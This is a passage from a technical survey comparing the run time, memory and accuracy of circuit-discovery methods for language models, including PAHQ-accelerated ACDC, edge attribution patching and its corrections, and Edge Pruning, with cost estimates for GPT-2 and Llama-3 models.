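Since the tests have to run in order, one remaining option is to make each one faster. Wang, Yang and colleagues do this by storing most of the model's numbers with fewer bits. This quantization often works well in ordinary use of language models, but ACDC depends on very small differences between two runs.

The 8-bit format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent, which sets the scale, and three for the mantissa, which holds the digits. It can fail in two ways. The first is underflow, where a number is too small for the format and becomes zero. The smallest positive number it can represent is $2^{-6}$ (about 0.016) at full precision and about 0.002 at reduced precision. ACDC thresholds can be as low as 0.001. If the effect of a patch rounds to zero, ACDC deletes the edge as though it had no effect.

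The second problem is that rounding can erase small changes when numbers are added. With only three mantissa bits, the available numbers from 16 upwards are 16, 18, 20 and so on. Suppose an entry of the residual stream is 16 and patching an edge raises it by 0.5. The new value rounds back to 16, so the change doesn't reach any later layer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the edges ACDC kept with the manually found circuits. Their score is the area under a curve that plots correctly included edges against wrongly included ones across all thresholds. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the Mary-and-John task, converting the whole model to 8 bits reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.53.

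PAHQ (per-attention-head quantization) relies on the fact that a test changes the output of only one node. When ACDC tests an edge that starts at an attention head, PAHQ computes that head in 32-bit precision and the other heads in 8-bit. MLPs and other components use a 16-bit format. A GPU can't mix precisions within one matrix multiplication, so PAHQ computes the queries, keys and values of all heads in 8-bit, computes those of the tested head again in 32-bit, and swaps them in. It then converts everything to 32-bit before the heads compute their attention, so that this step doesn't round away the difference.

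PAHQ saves GPU memory by keeping the 32-bit weights in the computer's main memory until it needs them. Fetching them for every test would be slow, but ACDC tests edges in a known order, so the next head is known in advance. PAHQ runs three queues in parallel, for loading weights, 8-bit computation and 32-bit computation. The weights for the tested head load while the GPU processes the other heads, so this stage takes about as long as the slower of the two activities instead of their sum.

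Most of the speedup over ordinary ACDC comes from this overlap. On GPT-2 small, ordinary ACDC took 99 minutes, and the search without any parallel queues took 94. The search took 72 minutes with only the two computation queues, 49 with only the loading queue, and 20 with all three.

In the main comparison, PAHQ reduced the run time from 99:18 to 20:36 minutes and memory use from 6.23 to 4.24 gigabytes. Its circuits were slightly worse than those of ordinary ACDC, with a recovery score of 0.96 instead of 0.98 on the Mary-and-John task and 0.89 instead of 0.95 on Python documentation. ACDC's 0.98 is higher than the 0.87 that Conmy and colleagues reported for the Mary-and-John task, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods within the paper than as absolute values.

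Using 16 bits instead of 8 for the less important heads improved the results only a little, but using 4 bits made the circuits nearly useless. With so few bits, the later layers could not pass on the small change, even though the tested head had computed it precisely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried larger versions of GPT-2. On GPT-2 XL, the circuit from PAHQ had a KL divergence of 0.88 from the full model, compared with 3.92 for the circuit from the gradient-based method EAP. This suggests that actual patching finds much more faithful circuits than a linear estimate, but the comparison omits run times and circuit sizes. It also omits ordinary ACDC, which they found needed too much computation at this size even with batches. They ran PAHQ on small batches of edges because testing edges one at a time took too long.

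PAHQ makes ACDC about 4.8 times faster on GPT-2 small. If the same speedup held for larger models, the higher estimate would fall from 17,500 to about 3,600 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B and from 3.8 million to about 790,000 for Llama-3-70B. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the speedup is measured against a 32-bit baseline and researchers usually load models of this size in 16-bit. PAHQ also doesn't reduce the number of tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fundamentally solve the scaling problem and that exhaustively patching models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters remains an open challenge.

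### When testing one at a time remains affordable

Patching is still practical on large models if there are few components to test. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* points out that patching $k$ components on $n$ examples takes a number of forward passes proportional to $nk$. With 200 examples of 20 tokens, testing all 1,056 heads and MLPs of Llama-3-8B takes about 3 minutes at the ideal rate, and testing the 5,200 of Llama-3-70B takes about 2 GPU-hours. If the software were as inefficient as in the 5.2-hour run, the tests would take about 12 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 500 for the 70B model, which a well-funded research group could still afford. Researchers have patched individual heads this way in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

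These tests can also run in parallel, because each one patches a single component in the otherwise intact model. But no test uses the results of the others, so the search can again miss backup heads.

Despite this weakness, patching can identify important components much better than an approximation that needs less compute. *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for selecting attention heads and individual neurons. In GPT-2, disabling about 35 components chosen by patching reduced accuracy on completing acronyms by 55% on average, though the result varied widely over three runs. Disabling a similar number chosen by a gradient estimate reduced accuracy by 0.2%.

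However, including neurons removes much of the computational advantage. Llama-3.2-1B, another model in their comparison, has 131,072 MLP neurons but only 512 heads. Zheng and colleagues limited running time to 48 hours and report a single run where a method was too slow for three.

A researcher who needs edges can shortlist components and then test only the connections among them. A hundred heads have at most about 15,000 edges between them, counting query, key and value inputs separately, which is less than half the number in GPT-2 small. Under the same assumptions as before, testing these edges in sequence takes 40 minutes to 160 hours of GPU time for Llama-3-8B, and 6 to 1,400 hours for Llama-3-70B.

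*APP* (2025), short for Accelerated Path Patching, similarly prunes the model for the task before patching. Later tests can't recover a head discarded in the first stage, so the shortlist has to be long enough to include heads that look unimportant on their own. But doubling the length of the shortlist quadruples the number of edges to test.

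## Scoring every edge at once with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from just two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* as a faster alternative to ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. The number of passes is the same for a model of any size, but the total arithmetic for scoring edges grows with the number of edges. The estimates can be far from the true effects.

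### Deriving the score

Let $x_i$ be the input of node $i$, or one of its query, key and value inputs if $i$ is an attention head. Patching the edge from node $j$ adds $\tilde{y}_j - y_j$ to this input, so the exact effect on the task metric $m$ is $m(x_i + \tilde{y}_j - y_j) - m(x_i)$, which takes a forward pass to measure. EAP replaces the curve of $m$ with its tangent at the clean input, which gives

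$$\Delta m \approx (\tilde{y}_j - y_j)^\top \nabla_{x_i} m$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} m$ is the rate at which the metric changes with the corresponding entry of $x_i$. In an invented example with two-entry vectors, the output of an S-inhibition head changes by $(2, -1)$ from the clean run to the corrupted run, and the gradient at a name mover's query input is $(-0.5, 0.3)$. The edge's score is $2 \times (-0.5) + (-1) \times 0.3 = -1.3$, so EAP predicts that patching this edge lowers the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by 1.3.

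The method is fast because each node's input is a sum of earlier nodes' outputs. A small change to $x_i$ has the same effect whichever earlier node it comes from, so all edges into $i$ share one gradient. All edges out of $j$ also share one difference. In Llama-3-8B, 1,057 differences and 3,105 gradients are enough to score all 1.59 million edges.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the output of every node.
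2. Run it on the clean input and subtract, keeping only the difference for each node.
3. Run the backward pass from the metric. At each node input, multiply the gradient by the stored differences of all earlier nodes.
4. Add up each edge's products over vector entries and token positions, then average over the examples.
5. Sort the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top $k$.

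Syed and colleagues used the logit difference and similar task metrics because the KL divergence from the full model can't be used. On the clean input that divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compares EAP with ACDC on how well each recovers circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP did better on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third. The comparison measures agreement with earlier human analyses, which may have missed edges.

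### What a constant number of passes leaves out

Each score is a dot product of two vectors of length $d$, the model's width, so scoring all edges takes about $2|\mathcal{G}|d$ FLOP per token. The two forward passes and the backward pass together take about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The table compares these two amounts in billions of FLOP per token.

| Model | Three passes | Dot products | Dot products as a share of the passes |
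|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.94 | 0.05 | 5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 12 | 7.2 | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 104 | 40 | 38% |
| Llama-3-70B | 560 | 650 | 116% |

If the software skips the weight gradients, the passes take about 6 FLOP per parameter instead of 8, and the shares rise to 7% for GPT-2 small, 27% for Llama-3-8B and 155% for Llama-3-70B.

The share depends mainly on the number of heads. A model has about $1.5L^2H^2$ edges, and a standard transformer has roughly $12Ld^2$ weights. If each head has dimension $d_h$, so that $d = Hd_h$, the ratio of the dot products to the passes is

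$$\frac{3L^2H^2d}{96Ld^2} = \frac{LH}{32\,d_h}$$

With heads of 128 dimensions, the two amounts of computation are equal at about 4,096 heads. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads and Llama-3-70B has 5,120. GPT-2 XL has a high share for its size because its heads have only 64 dimensions. Counting shared keys and values once, as in the smaller Llama graphs, lowers the share to about 10% for Llama-3-8B and 49% for Llama-3-70B.

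This arithmetic suits a GPU because a program can score all edges into a layer with a single matrix multiplication. A simple program might multiply every difference by every gradient, including pairs in which the source comes after the receiver. That roughly doubles the work, and half the scores in the resulting table are meaningless.

EAP still takes far less compute than ACDC. With 200 pairs of 20-token prompts and the same ideal rate of $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, it would take about 0.8 seconds for Llama-3-8B and 12 seconds for Llama-3-70B. The corresponding estimates for ACDC were 70 and 15,000 GPU-hours. Actual software is much slower. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), EAP took 1.6 seconds to score GPT-2 small's edges on 100 examples with an L40S GPU, although the arithmetic would take about 0.02 seconds even at a quarter of the ideal rate.

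### Memory for differences, gradients and scores

EAP has to keep each source node's difference in memory until the backward pass reaches the last input that uses it. In 16-bit precision, the differences for Llama-3-8B's 1,057 sources, with 4,096 entries each, take 8.7 megabytes per token. Those for Llama-3-70B's 5,201 sources, with 8,192 entries each, take 85 megabytes per token.

The table compares these figures with the other large items. The second row is a rough estimate of what any backward pass has to keep, excluding the attention patterns, which are small for short prompts. The third row applies only if the program stores the gradients instead of using them immediately.

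| Memory | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source differences, per token | 0.24 MB | 8.7 MB | 85 MB |
| Ordinary activations for the backward pass, per token | 0.3 MB | 5 MB | 27 MB |
| Gradients at every node input, per token | 0.7 MB | 25 MB | 253 MB |
| Score table in 32-bit precision, in total | 0.13 MB | 6.4 MB | 159 MB |

The source differences grow faster than the ordinary activations because each layer has a separate full-width vector for every head. The score table doesn't grow with the text because the program adds the scores from each new token and example to the same entries.

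Storing the source differences for a batch of 32 prompt pairs of 20 tokens each therefore takes 5.5 gigabytes in Llama-3-8B and 55 gigabytes in Llama-3-70B, on top of 16 and 140 gigabytes for the weights. A single prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 85 gigabytes in Llama-3-70B, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold even without the weights. Smaller batches need less memory but use the GPU less efficiently.

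Computing a separate gradient for each head's query, key and value can also take extra memory. A simple program gives each of these inputs its own copy of the residual stream. If the software keeps all the copies for the backward pass, they take another 25 megabytes per token in Llama-3-8B and 252 in Llama-3-70B. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) name this separate storage as one reason why edge methods are computationally demanding. In EAP, the copies within a layer all hold the same numbers, so a more careful program can keep just one per layer and separate only the gradients.

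### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP takes the gradient only at the clean input. EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older method for attributing a network's output to its inputs. With $S$ steps, the score is

$$(\tilde{y}_j - y_j)^\top\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_{x_i} m\Big|_{\,\tilde{y}_0 + \frac{k}{S}(y_0 - \tilde{y}_0)}$$

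At step $k$, the program mixes the clean and corrupted token vectors, with a clean share of $k/S$, then runs the model on the mixture and computes the gradients. With five steps, the mixtures are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. Another version mixes the activations inside the model. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes each of its steps as applying every patch partially.

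Most of these points lie away from the clean input, so the gradient of the KL divergence is no longer always zero, and the KL divergence can be used as a metric.

Each step of EAP-IG takes one forward and one backward pass, and the source differences take two more forward passes. The total for $S$ steps is about $4 + 6S$ FLOP per parameter per token. Five steps take about 34 FLOP per parameter per token, a little over four times as much as EAP. In Zhang and Wang's timings on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds and EAP took 1.6.

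A program can score all edges at every step and add up the scores, which requires no additional memory but repeats the dot products $S$ times. Alternatively, it can add up the gradients over the steps and take the dot products with the source differences once at the end. Both give the same result, apart from rounding, because the score is proportional to the gradient.

For Llama-3-8B, five rounds of dot products take 65 billion FLOP per token, compared with 272 billion for the passes. Storing the summed gradients would save only 15% of the total and require 25 megabytes per token, so scoring at every step is usually better. For Llama-3-70B, the five rounds take 3.2 trillion FLOP per token and the passes take 2.4 trillion. Storing the gradients saves 46% of the total but requires 162 gigabytes for a batch of 640 tokens. Using 32-bit precision, which keeps small gradients from being rounded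 away, doubles the memory required.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching on a Python documentation task, which uses a model small enough to test every edge. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so EAP's estimates were on average about twice the size of the true effects. For the edges with the largest errors, the metric rose steeply at first as they moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value, then levelled off, which a tangent at the clean value doesn't capture.

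Attention can cause the opposite error, because the softmax function that turns a head's match scores into attention weights is nearly flat when one position already receives almost all the attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions and the first one's score is 8 higher. The first position's attention weight is 0.9997, and the slope is only 0.0003. If a patch lowers its score by 10, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The linear estimate is a drop of 0.003, so the edge looks irrelevant even though patching it moves most of the head's attention to the other position. Averaging the slope at five points between the original and patched scores, as EAP-IG does in effect, gives an estimated drop of 0.75.

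Effects can also cancel, because a node often influences the output both directly and through later nodes that counteract it, as backup heads do. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.9, the total is 0.1, and a 10% error in either part is about five times the total. The backward pass adds these paths together before EAP computes a score, so the score doesn't show that two large effects nearly canceled.

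Layer normalisation, which rescales a node's input according to its overall size, causes errors in the linear estimate when one source makes up much of that input. For example, dividing the input $(30, 3)$ by the root mean square of its entries changes the second entry to 0.14. If a patch sets the 30 to zero, the root mean square shrinks and the second entry becomes 1.41. The linear estimate predicts a rise of 0.14, but the true rise is 1.27. For small patches, normalisation is close to linear and causes little error.

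Zhang and Wang measured such errors in larger models, using attention heads as nodes. For each prompt, they averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% on the Mary-and-John task and 53% on completing factual statements. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 61% on factual statements.

An error of this kind can change which nodes are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 had a true effect of 0.77 on the Mary-and-John task, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching, the version of this estimate for nodes, estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit made of its top 20 heads would have left that head out.

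### Repairing attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP* in 2024 to reduce errors from the softmax and from cancellation. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This removes the error in the softmax example above without additional passes. Haklay and colleagues also recompute the attention weights for edges between token positions.

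Correcting for cancellation takes more compute. One method repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the scores. If two paths cancel, blocking one reveals the effect of the other. This takes one backward pass per layer, 32 for Llama-3-8B and 80 for Llama-3-70B. All the passes together take roughly 11 to 17 times as much compute as EAP's passes for the smaller model and 27 to 41 times as much for the larger one. Scoring edges rather than nodes also requires repeating the dot products for each backward pass.

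The benefit of AtP* has been modest in later comparisons. Zhang and Wang found no official code, so they wrote their own version and counted its compute as a single backward pass. On Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for MLP neurons.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the replacement as a signal that conserves attribution from one layer to the next. An ordinary gradient need not conserve attribution and can nearly vanish at a saturated softmax. RelP needs only one backward pass, so it uses about as much compute and memory as EAP and about a quarter as much as EAP-IG with five steps.

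RelP takes less compute than EAP-IG, but the two methods find different circuits. Li and Subramani ran both on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using heads and MLPs as nodes. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the nodes that appeared in either one. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. This comparison alone doesn't show which method is more accurate.

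### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the corrected estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx \delta^\top \nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

A program can compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ without writing out $H$, which has 16.8 million entries for a vector with 4,096 entries. It computes the gradient, takes the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$, and differentiates the resulting number.

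The second backward pass goes through the graph of the first, so the whole computation takes almost three times as long. On an L40S, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds for Pythia-410M and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds for Pythia-2.8B.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8% on the Mary-and-John task, but only from 53% to 51% on factual statements. It can also make an estimate worse. On the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-410M, activations changed so much that the correction overshot, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%, but required ten backward passes. A single correction also doesn't solve the saturation problem. In the softmax example, it raises the estimated drop from 0.003 to 0.02, while the true drop is 0.88.

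To save compute, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the linear estimate, and they flag an edge if its score exceeds 0.3. They estimate that correcting only the flagged edges would add at most 20% to the running time of EAP. They base this on GPT-2 small, where they flagged 7% of edges, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, where they flagged 15%.

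This estimate has a problem: the reliability score contains the term $\delta^\top H\delta$, so a program that has computed the score already has the correction. Flagging saves computation only if the program can get its flags with less computation, for example by computing them on a few prompts and reusing them on the rest. The 20% would then apply only to the remaining prompts.

Correcting many edges at once raises a further difficulty. A single Hessian-vector product can cover all components if the program changes all of them together, but the value for component $i$ is then

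$$\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The part before the sum is the correction for patching $i$ alone, and the rest comes from interactions with other components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured these interactions on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen3-8B. With all 1,152 heads included, their combined size was typically 77 times that of a head's own term, compared with about 6 times with 32 heads.

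An exact correction therefore requires a separate product for each component. Zhang and Wang report correcting GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 100 examples in 5.8 seconds, which is far too short for the 3.2 million separate products that would require. However, their results on the quality of edge circuits come from correcting each edge separately, so the short running time and the good circuits probably come from different computations.

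### Spending the budget on exact tests

A correction that needs its own passes for each component should be compared with exact patching, which takes one forward pass per component and has no approximation error. Zhang and colleagues timed exact patching and Hessian-vector products on Qwen3-8B with an H100. An exact test of one head took 0.009 seconds in batches of 16, and a Hessian-vector product took 0.13 seconds, so they concluded that one product takes about as long as 15 exact tests.

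At this rate, testing all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B exactly takes about 10 seconds per prompt, or 34 minutes for 200 prompts, so a researcher who only needs scores for heads hardly needs gradients. But Qwen3-8B has about 2.02 million edges by the edge formula, and testing them all exactly would take about five hours per prompt even if testing an edge took no longer than testing a head. Separate second-order corrections would take about 73 hours.

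Integrating the gradient for one head at a time is also slower than exact patching. Unlike EAP-IG, which moves all activations together, this method changes a single head and converges on its exact effect. With ten steps, it takes ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate what exact patching measures in one forward pass. Zhang and Wang put its running time on Llama-3.1-8B at about 25 GPU-days per task, which seems too high. In Zhang and colleagues' later timings on Gemma-2-9B, one step for one neuron took about 0.07 seconds on the same type of GPU. At that speed, the 10,240 steps for all heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 12 minutes per prompt, or 10 hours for 50 prompts and 41 hours for 200.

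Zhang and colleagues use a small number of exact tests to correct many gradient estimates. Their method, Guided-AP, works on all the neurons in one MLP layer:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Test 64 neurons exactly, chosen evenly from those with small and large estimates.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to every untested estimate.
4. Test the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates and use the exact results for them.

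This works because the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues got an average error 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same time testing only the largest estimates. The 64 neurons have to be representative. Computing the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

They didn't apply the method to edges. Errors might follow a similar pattern there, but because edges interact, accurately measuring each edge's effect doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

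Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. In their test on Python documentation, the combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone. If EAP keeps 1% of the edges, ACDC needs about a hundredth of the tests. The earlier estimates then fall to between 0.7 and 175 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B, and to between 150 and 38,000 for Llama-3-70B. As with a shortlist of heads, the second stage cannot recover what the first discards, which here can include edges into a head with saturated attention.

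### Gradients without corrupted prompts

All of these methods need a corrupted version of each prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses paraphrases instead. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase and averages the gradients of prompts with the same meaning. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the gradients for different prompts have in common. The heads and MLP matrices that contribute most to these directions get the highest scores.

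Each paraphrase needs only one forward and one backward pass. For $N$ prompts and a block of $d_k$ weights, the decomposition takes time proportional to $d_k N^2$, which is small compared with the time for the passes if $N$ is around 100.

Memory is the main obstacle in a large model, because each averaged gradient has one entry for every weight it covers. In Llama-3-8B, the value, output and MLP matrices have about 6.3 billion weights, so one gradient takes about 13 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, and a hundred take about 1.3 terabytes. A program could process one block at a time, but it would have to write the gradients to disk or repeat the passes. The method also ranks components rather than edges, and the experiments cover only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

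### Measured runs on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on large models. The times below are for one prompt, and the ranges cover different tasks. For Gemma and the two larger Qwen models, the times cover one MLP layer and exclude loading the model.

| Model | Hardware | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 L40S | Attribution patching, 14,336 neurons | 0.3 s |
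| Gemma-2-9B | 1 L40S | Guided-AP with 256 exact tests | 1.3–2.7 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 L40S | Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 19 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 L40S | Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 4 steps | 73–74 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 L40S | Exact tests of all 14,336 neurons | 53–125 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 L40S | Attribution patching, 17,408 neurons | 0.4 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 L40S | Guided-AP with 256 exact tests | 1.6–3.0 s |
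| Qwen3-32B | 4 L40S | Attribution patching, 25,600 neurons | 0.8–0.9 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 L40S | Guided-AP with 256 exact tests | 3.5–6.5 s |
| Qwen3-8B | H100 | One exact test of a head | 0.009 s |
| Qwen3-8B | H100 | One Hessian-vector product | 0.13 s |

On Gemma-2-9B, correcting just 256 neurons took about 65 times as long as computing the linear estimate for the whole layer. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% Zhang and Wang estimated for small models, but it is consistent with exact corrections needing a separate product for each component.

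Methods that needed more computation weren't always more accurate. In the same comparison, on the Mary-and-John task, the total error was 1.5% of the total effect for attribution patching, 1.3% for the second-order correction and 0.95% for Guided-AP. Ranking neurons with AtP* and then testing the top ones exactly gave an error of 1.3% and took 3.5 seconds. These percentages are much lower than the 20% for heads in Llama-3.1-8B, partly because they cover all neurons in a layer, not just the five most important components.

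The number of exact tests needed to correct the estimates depends on the task. To bring the error on Gemma-2-9B down to 1% by testing only the largest estimates, Zhang and colleagues needed 2,416 exact tests per layer for the Mary-and-John task, which took 16 seconds. For choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, they needed only 32 tests, which took 0.4 seconds.

Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task for the second-order correction of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These runs also score components, not edges. Mueller and colleagues used EAP and EAP-IG to score edges in Llama-3.1-8B for their benchmark, so these methods can run on a model of this size. The weights of Llama-3-70B alone require several GPUs.

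## Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) adjusts all edges together, whereas EAP scores each edge as if the rest of the model stayed intact and ACDC decides on edges in a fixed order. Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to train one new number per edge, called a mask. The number of training steps needn't grow with the number of edges, but each step takes much more memory than an ordinary run of the model.

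### Masks between 0 and 1

A mask of 1 keeps an edge, and a mask of 0 replaces the edge's value with its corrupted counterpart. Gradient descent can't work with a choice between two values, so during training the masks can lie anywhere in between. Node $i$ then receives

$$x_i = \sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big]$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the mask of the edge from $j$ to $i$. In an invented example, one entry of an S-inhibition head's output is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. With a mask of 0.7, the name mover head receives $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 1.1$ from it.

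The input changes smoothly with the mask, so the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ has a gradient for every mask:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{ji}} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)^\top \nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}$$

This gradient is the EAP score, apart from the sign, with the loss in place of the task metric. EAP computes it once with every edge intact, while Edge Pruning recomputes it at every step in a model that is already partly pruned. If two heads can each compensate for the other, neither seems to matter at first. Once training lowers the mask of one, the gradient for the other grows, and training can keep that second head.

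The loss adds two terms. One is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the masked model. The other penalises the difference between the current sparsity $s$ and a target $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1 (t-s) + \lambda_2 (t-s)^2$$

On GPT-2 small, the target rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so edges disappear gradually. The program also trains $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, but to increase the loss, which makes the penalty harsher while the circuit misses its target. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it above 1, a sparsity that no circuit can reach.

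A mask of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any circuit, so the masks have to end up near 0 or 1. At each step, the program adds random noise to every mask, stretches the result from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04, then 0, while a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04, then 1. After training, the program averages all the masks to get the share of edges to keep and looks for the threshold that keeps exactly this share. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

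Training with edge masks alone tended to get stuck at low sparsities, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node that multiplies the masks of all edges leaving it. Turning off one early head in GPT-2 small removes about 400 edges at once.

On a version of the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 98.8% sparsity that was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8%, with over 2.65 times fewer edges. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers compiled from short programs. For the program that reverses a list, however, Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble setting the learning rate of the penalty and trained for 6,000 steps. They also used pilot runs to choose the node targets on GPT-2 small. Such trial runs add to the compute needed for a large model, where each one takes a lot.

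### Why every node needs its own input

In an ordinary run, all heads in a layer read the same residual stream. With masks, each head's query, key and value inputs are different mixtures of the earlier outputs, so the model can't keep one running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues instead store every node's output in a list and build each input from it.

EAP can avoid using most of this memory because its copies of the stream within a layer are identical. In Edge Pruning the copies differ, and the backward pass needs them. The table estimates the minimum memory in 16-bit precision if the software keeps everything until the backward pass. The third row uses the batch size and padded prompt length from the GPT-2 small experiments. The last row allows 16 bytes per mask for its value, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser stores.

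| Memory | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed inputs, per token | 0.7 MB | 25 MB | 50 MB | 253 MB |
| Masked-run and corrupted outputs, per token | 0.5 MB | 17 MB | 34 MB | 170 MB |
| Both, for 32 prompts of 64 tokens | 2.4 GB | 88 GB | 170 GB | 867 GB |
| Edge masks and their training data, in total | 0.5 MB | 25 MB | 62 MB | 635 MB |

Nearly all the memory goes to the activations rather than the masks, and it grows with prompt length and batch size. Real programs need much more than these minimums. Haider and colleagues measured 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small, partly because the software keeps other activations too. Checkpointing, which recomputes activations during the backward pass, reduces memory use but takes extra time.

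The compute per step also depends on the number of edges. Mixing the inputs takes one multiplication and one addition for each entry of each edge's vector. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, split evenly between calculating the masks' gradients and carrying gradients to earlier nodes. The total is about $6|\mathcal{G}|d$ FLOP per token, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of edges and $d$ is the model's width. Running the model adds about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which covers a clean run, a corrupted run, and a forward and backward pass with the masks in place.

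In Llama-3-8B, the edges then take about 39 billion FLOP per token and the passes take 64 billion. In Llama-3-70B, the edges take 1.95 trillion and the passes take 0.56 trillion. Edge Pruning repeats this work at each of several thousand steps, whereas EAP scores the edges once per example.

### Run times on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on the Mary-and-John task with one H100 GPU. All the circuits had a sparsity of about 96.6%. Each cell gives the run time in seconds and the KL divergence from the full model.

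| Examples | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18,783 s, KL 0.92 | 21 s, KL 3.47 | 2,756 s, KL 0.25 |
| 400 | 40,759 s, KL 0.88 | 43 s, KL 3.66 | 2,931 s, KL 0.22 |
| 100,000 | – | 12,260 s, KL 3.78 | 3,042 s, KL 0.20 |

With 200 examples, Edge Pruning was about seven times as fast as ACDC but 130 times slower than EAP. Its circuits were by far the most faithful. Bhaskar and colleagues give a divergence of 0.69 for choosing randomly between the two names, so the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than guessing by this measure.

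Edge Pruning's run time hardly changes as the dataset grows. In an appendix to *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues object that this is because the number of steps is fixed. Every run has 3,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 96,000 examples in total. That is 480 passes through a dataset of 200 examples, but slightly less than one pass through a dataset of 100,000. Bhaskar and colleagues say they fixed the number of steps, but their timings can't show how long training would take to converge on more data.

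Wang, Yang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on an H20, a GPU with a much lower peak arithmetic rate than the H100, and varied the number of steps.

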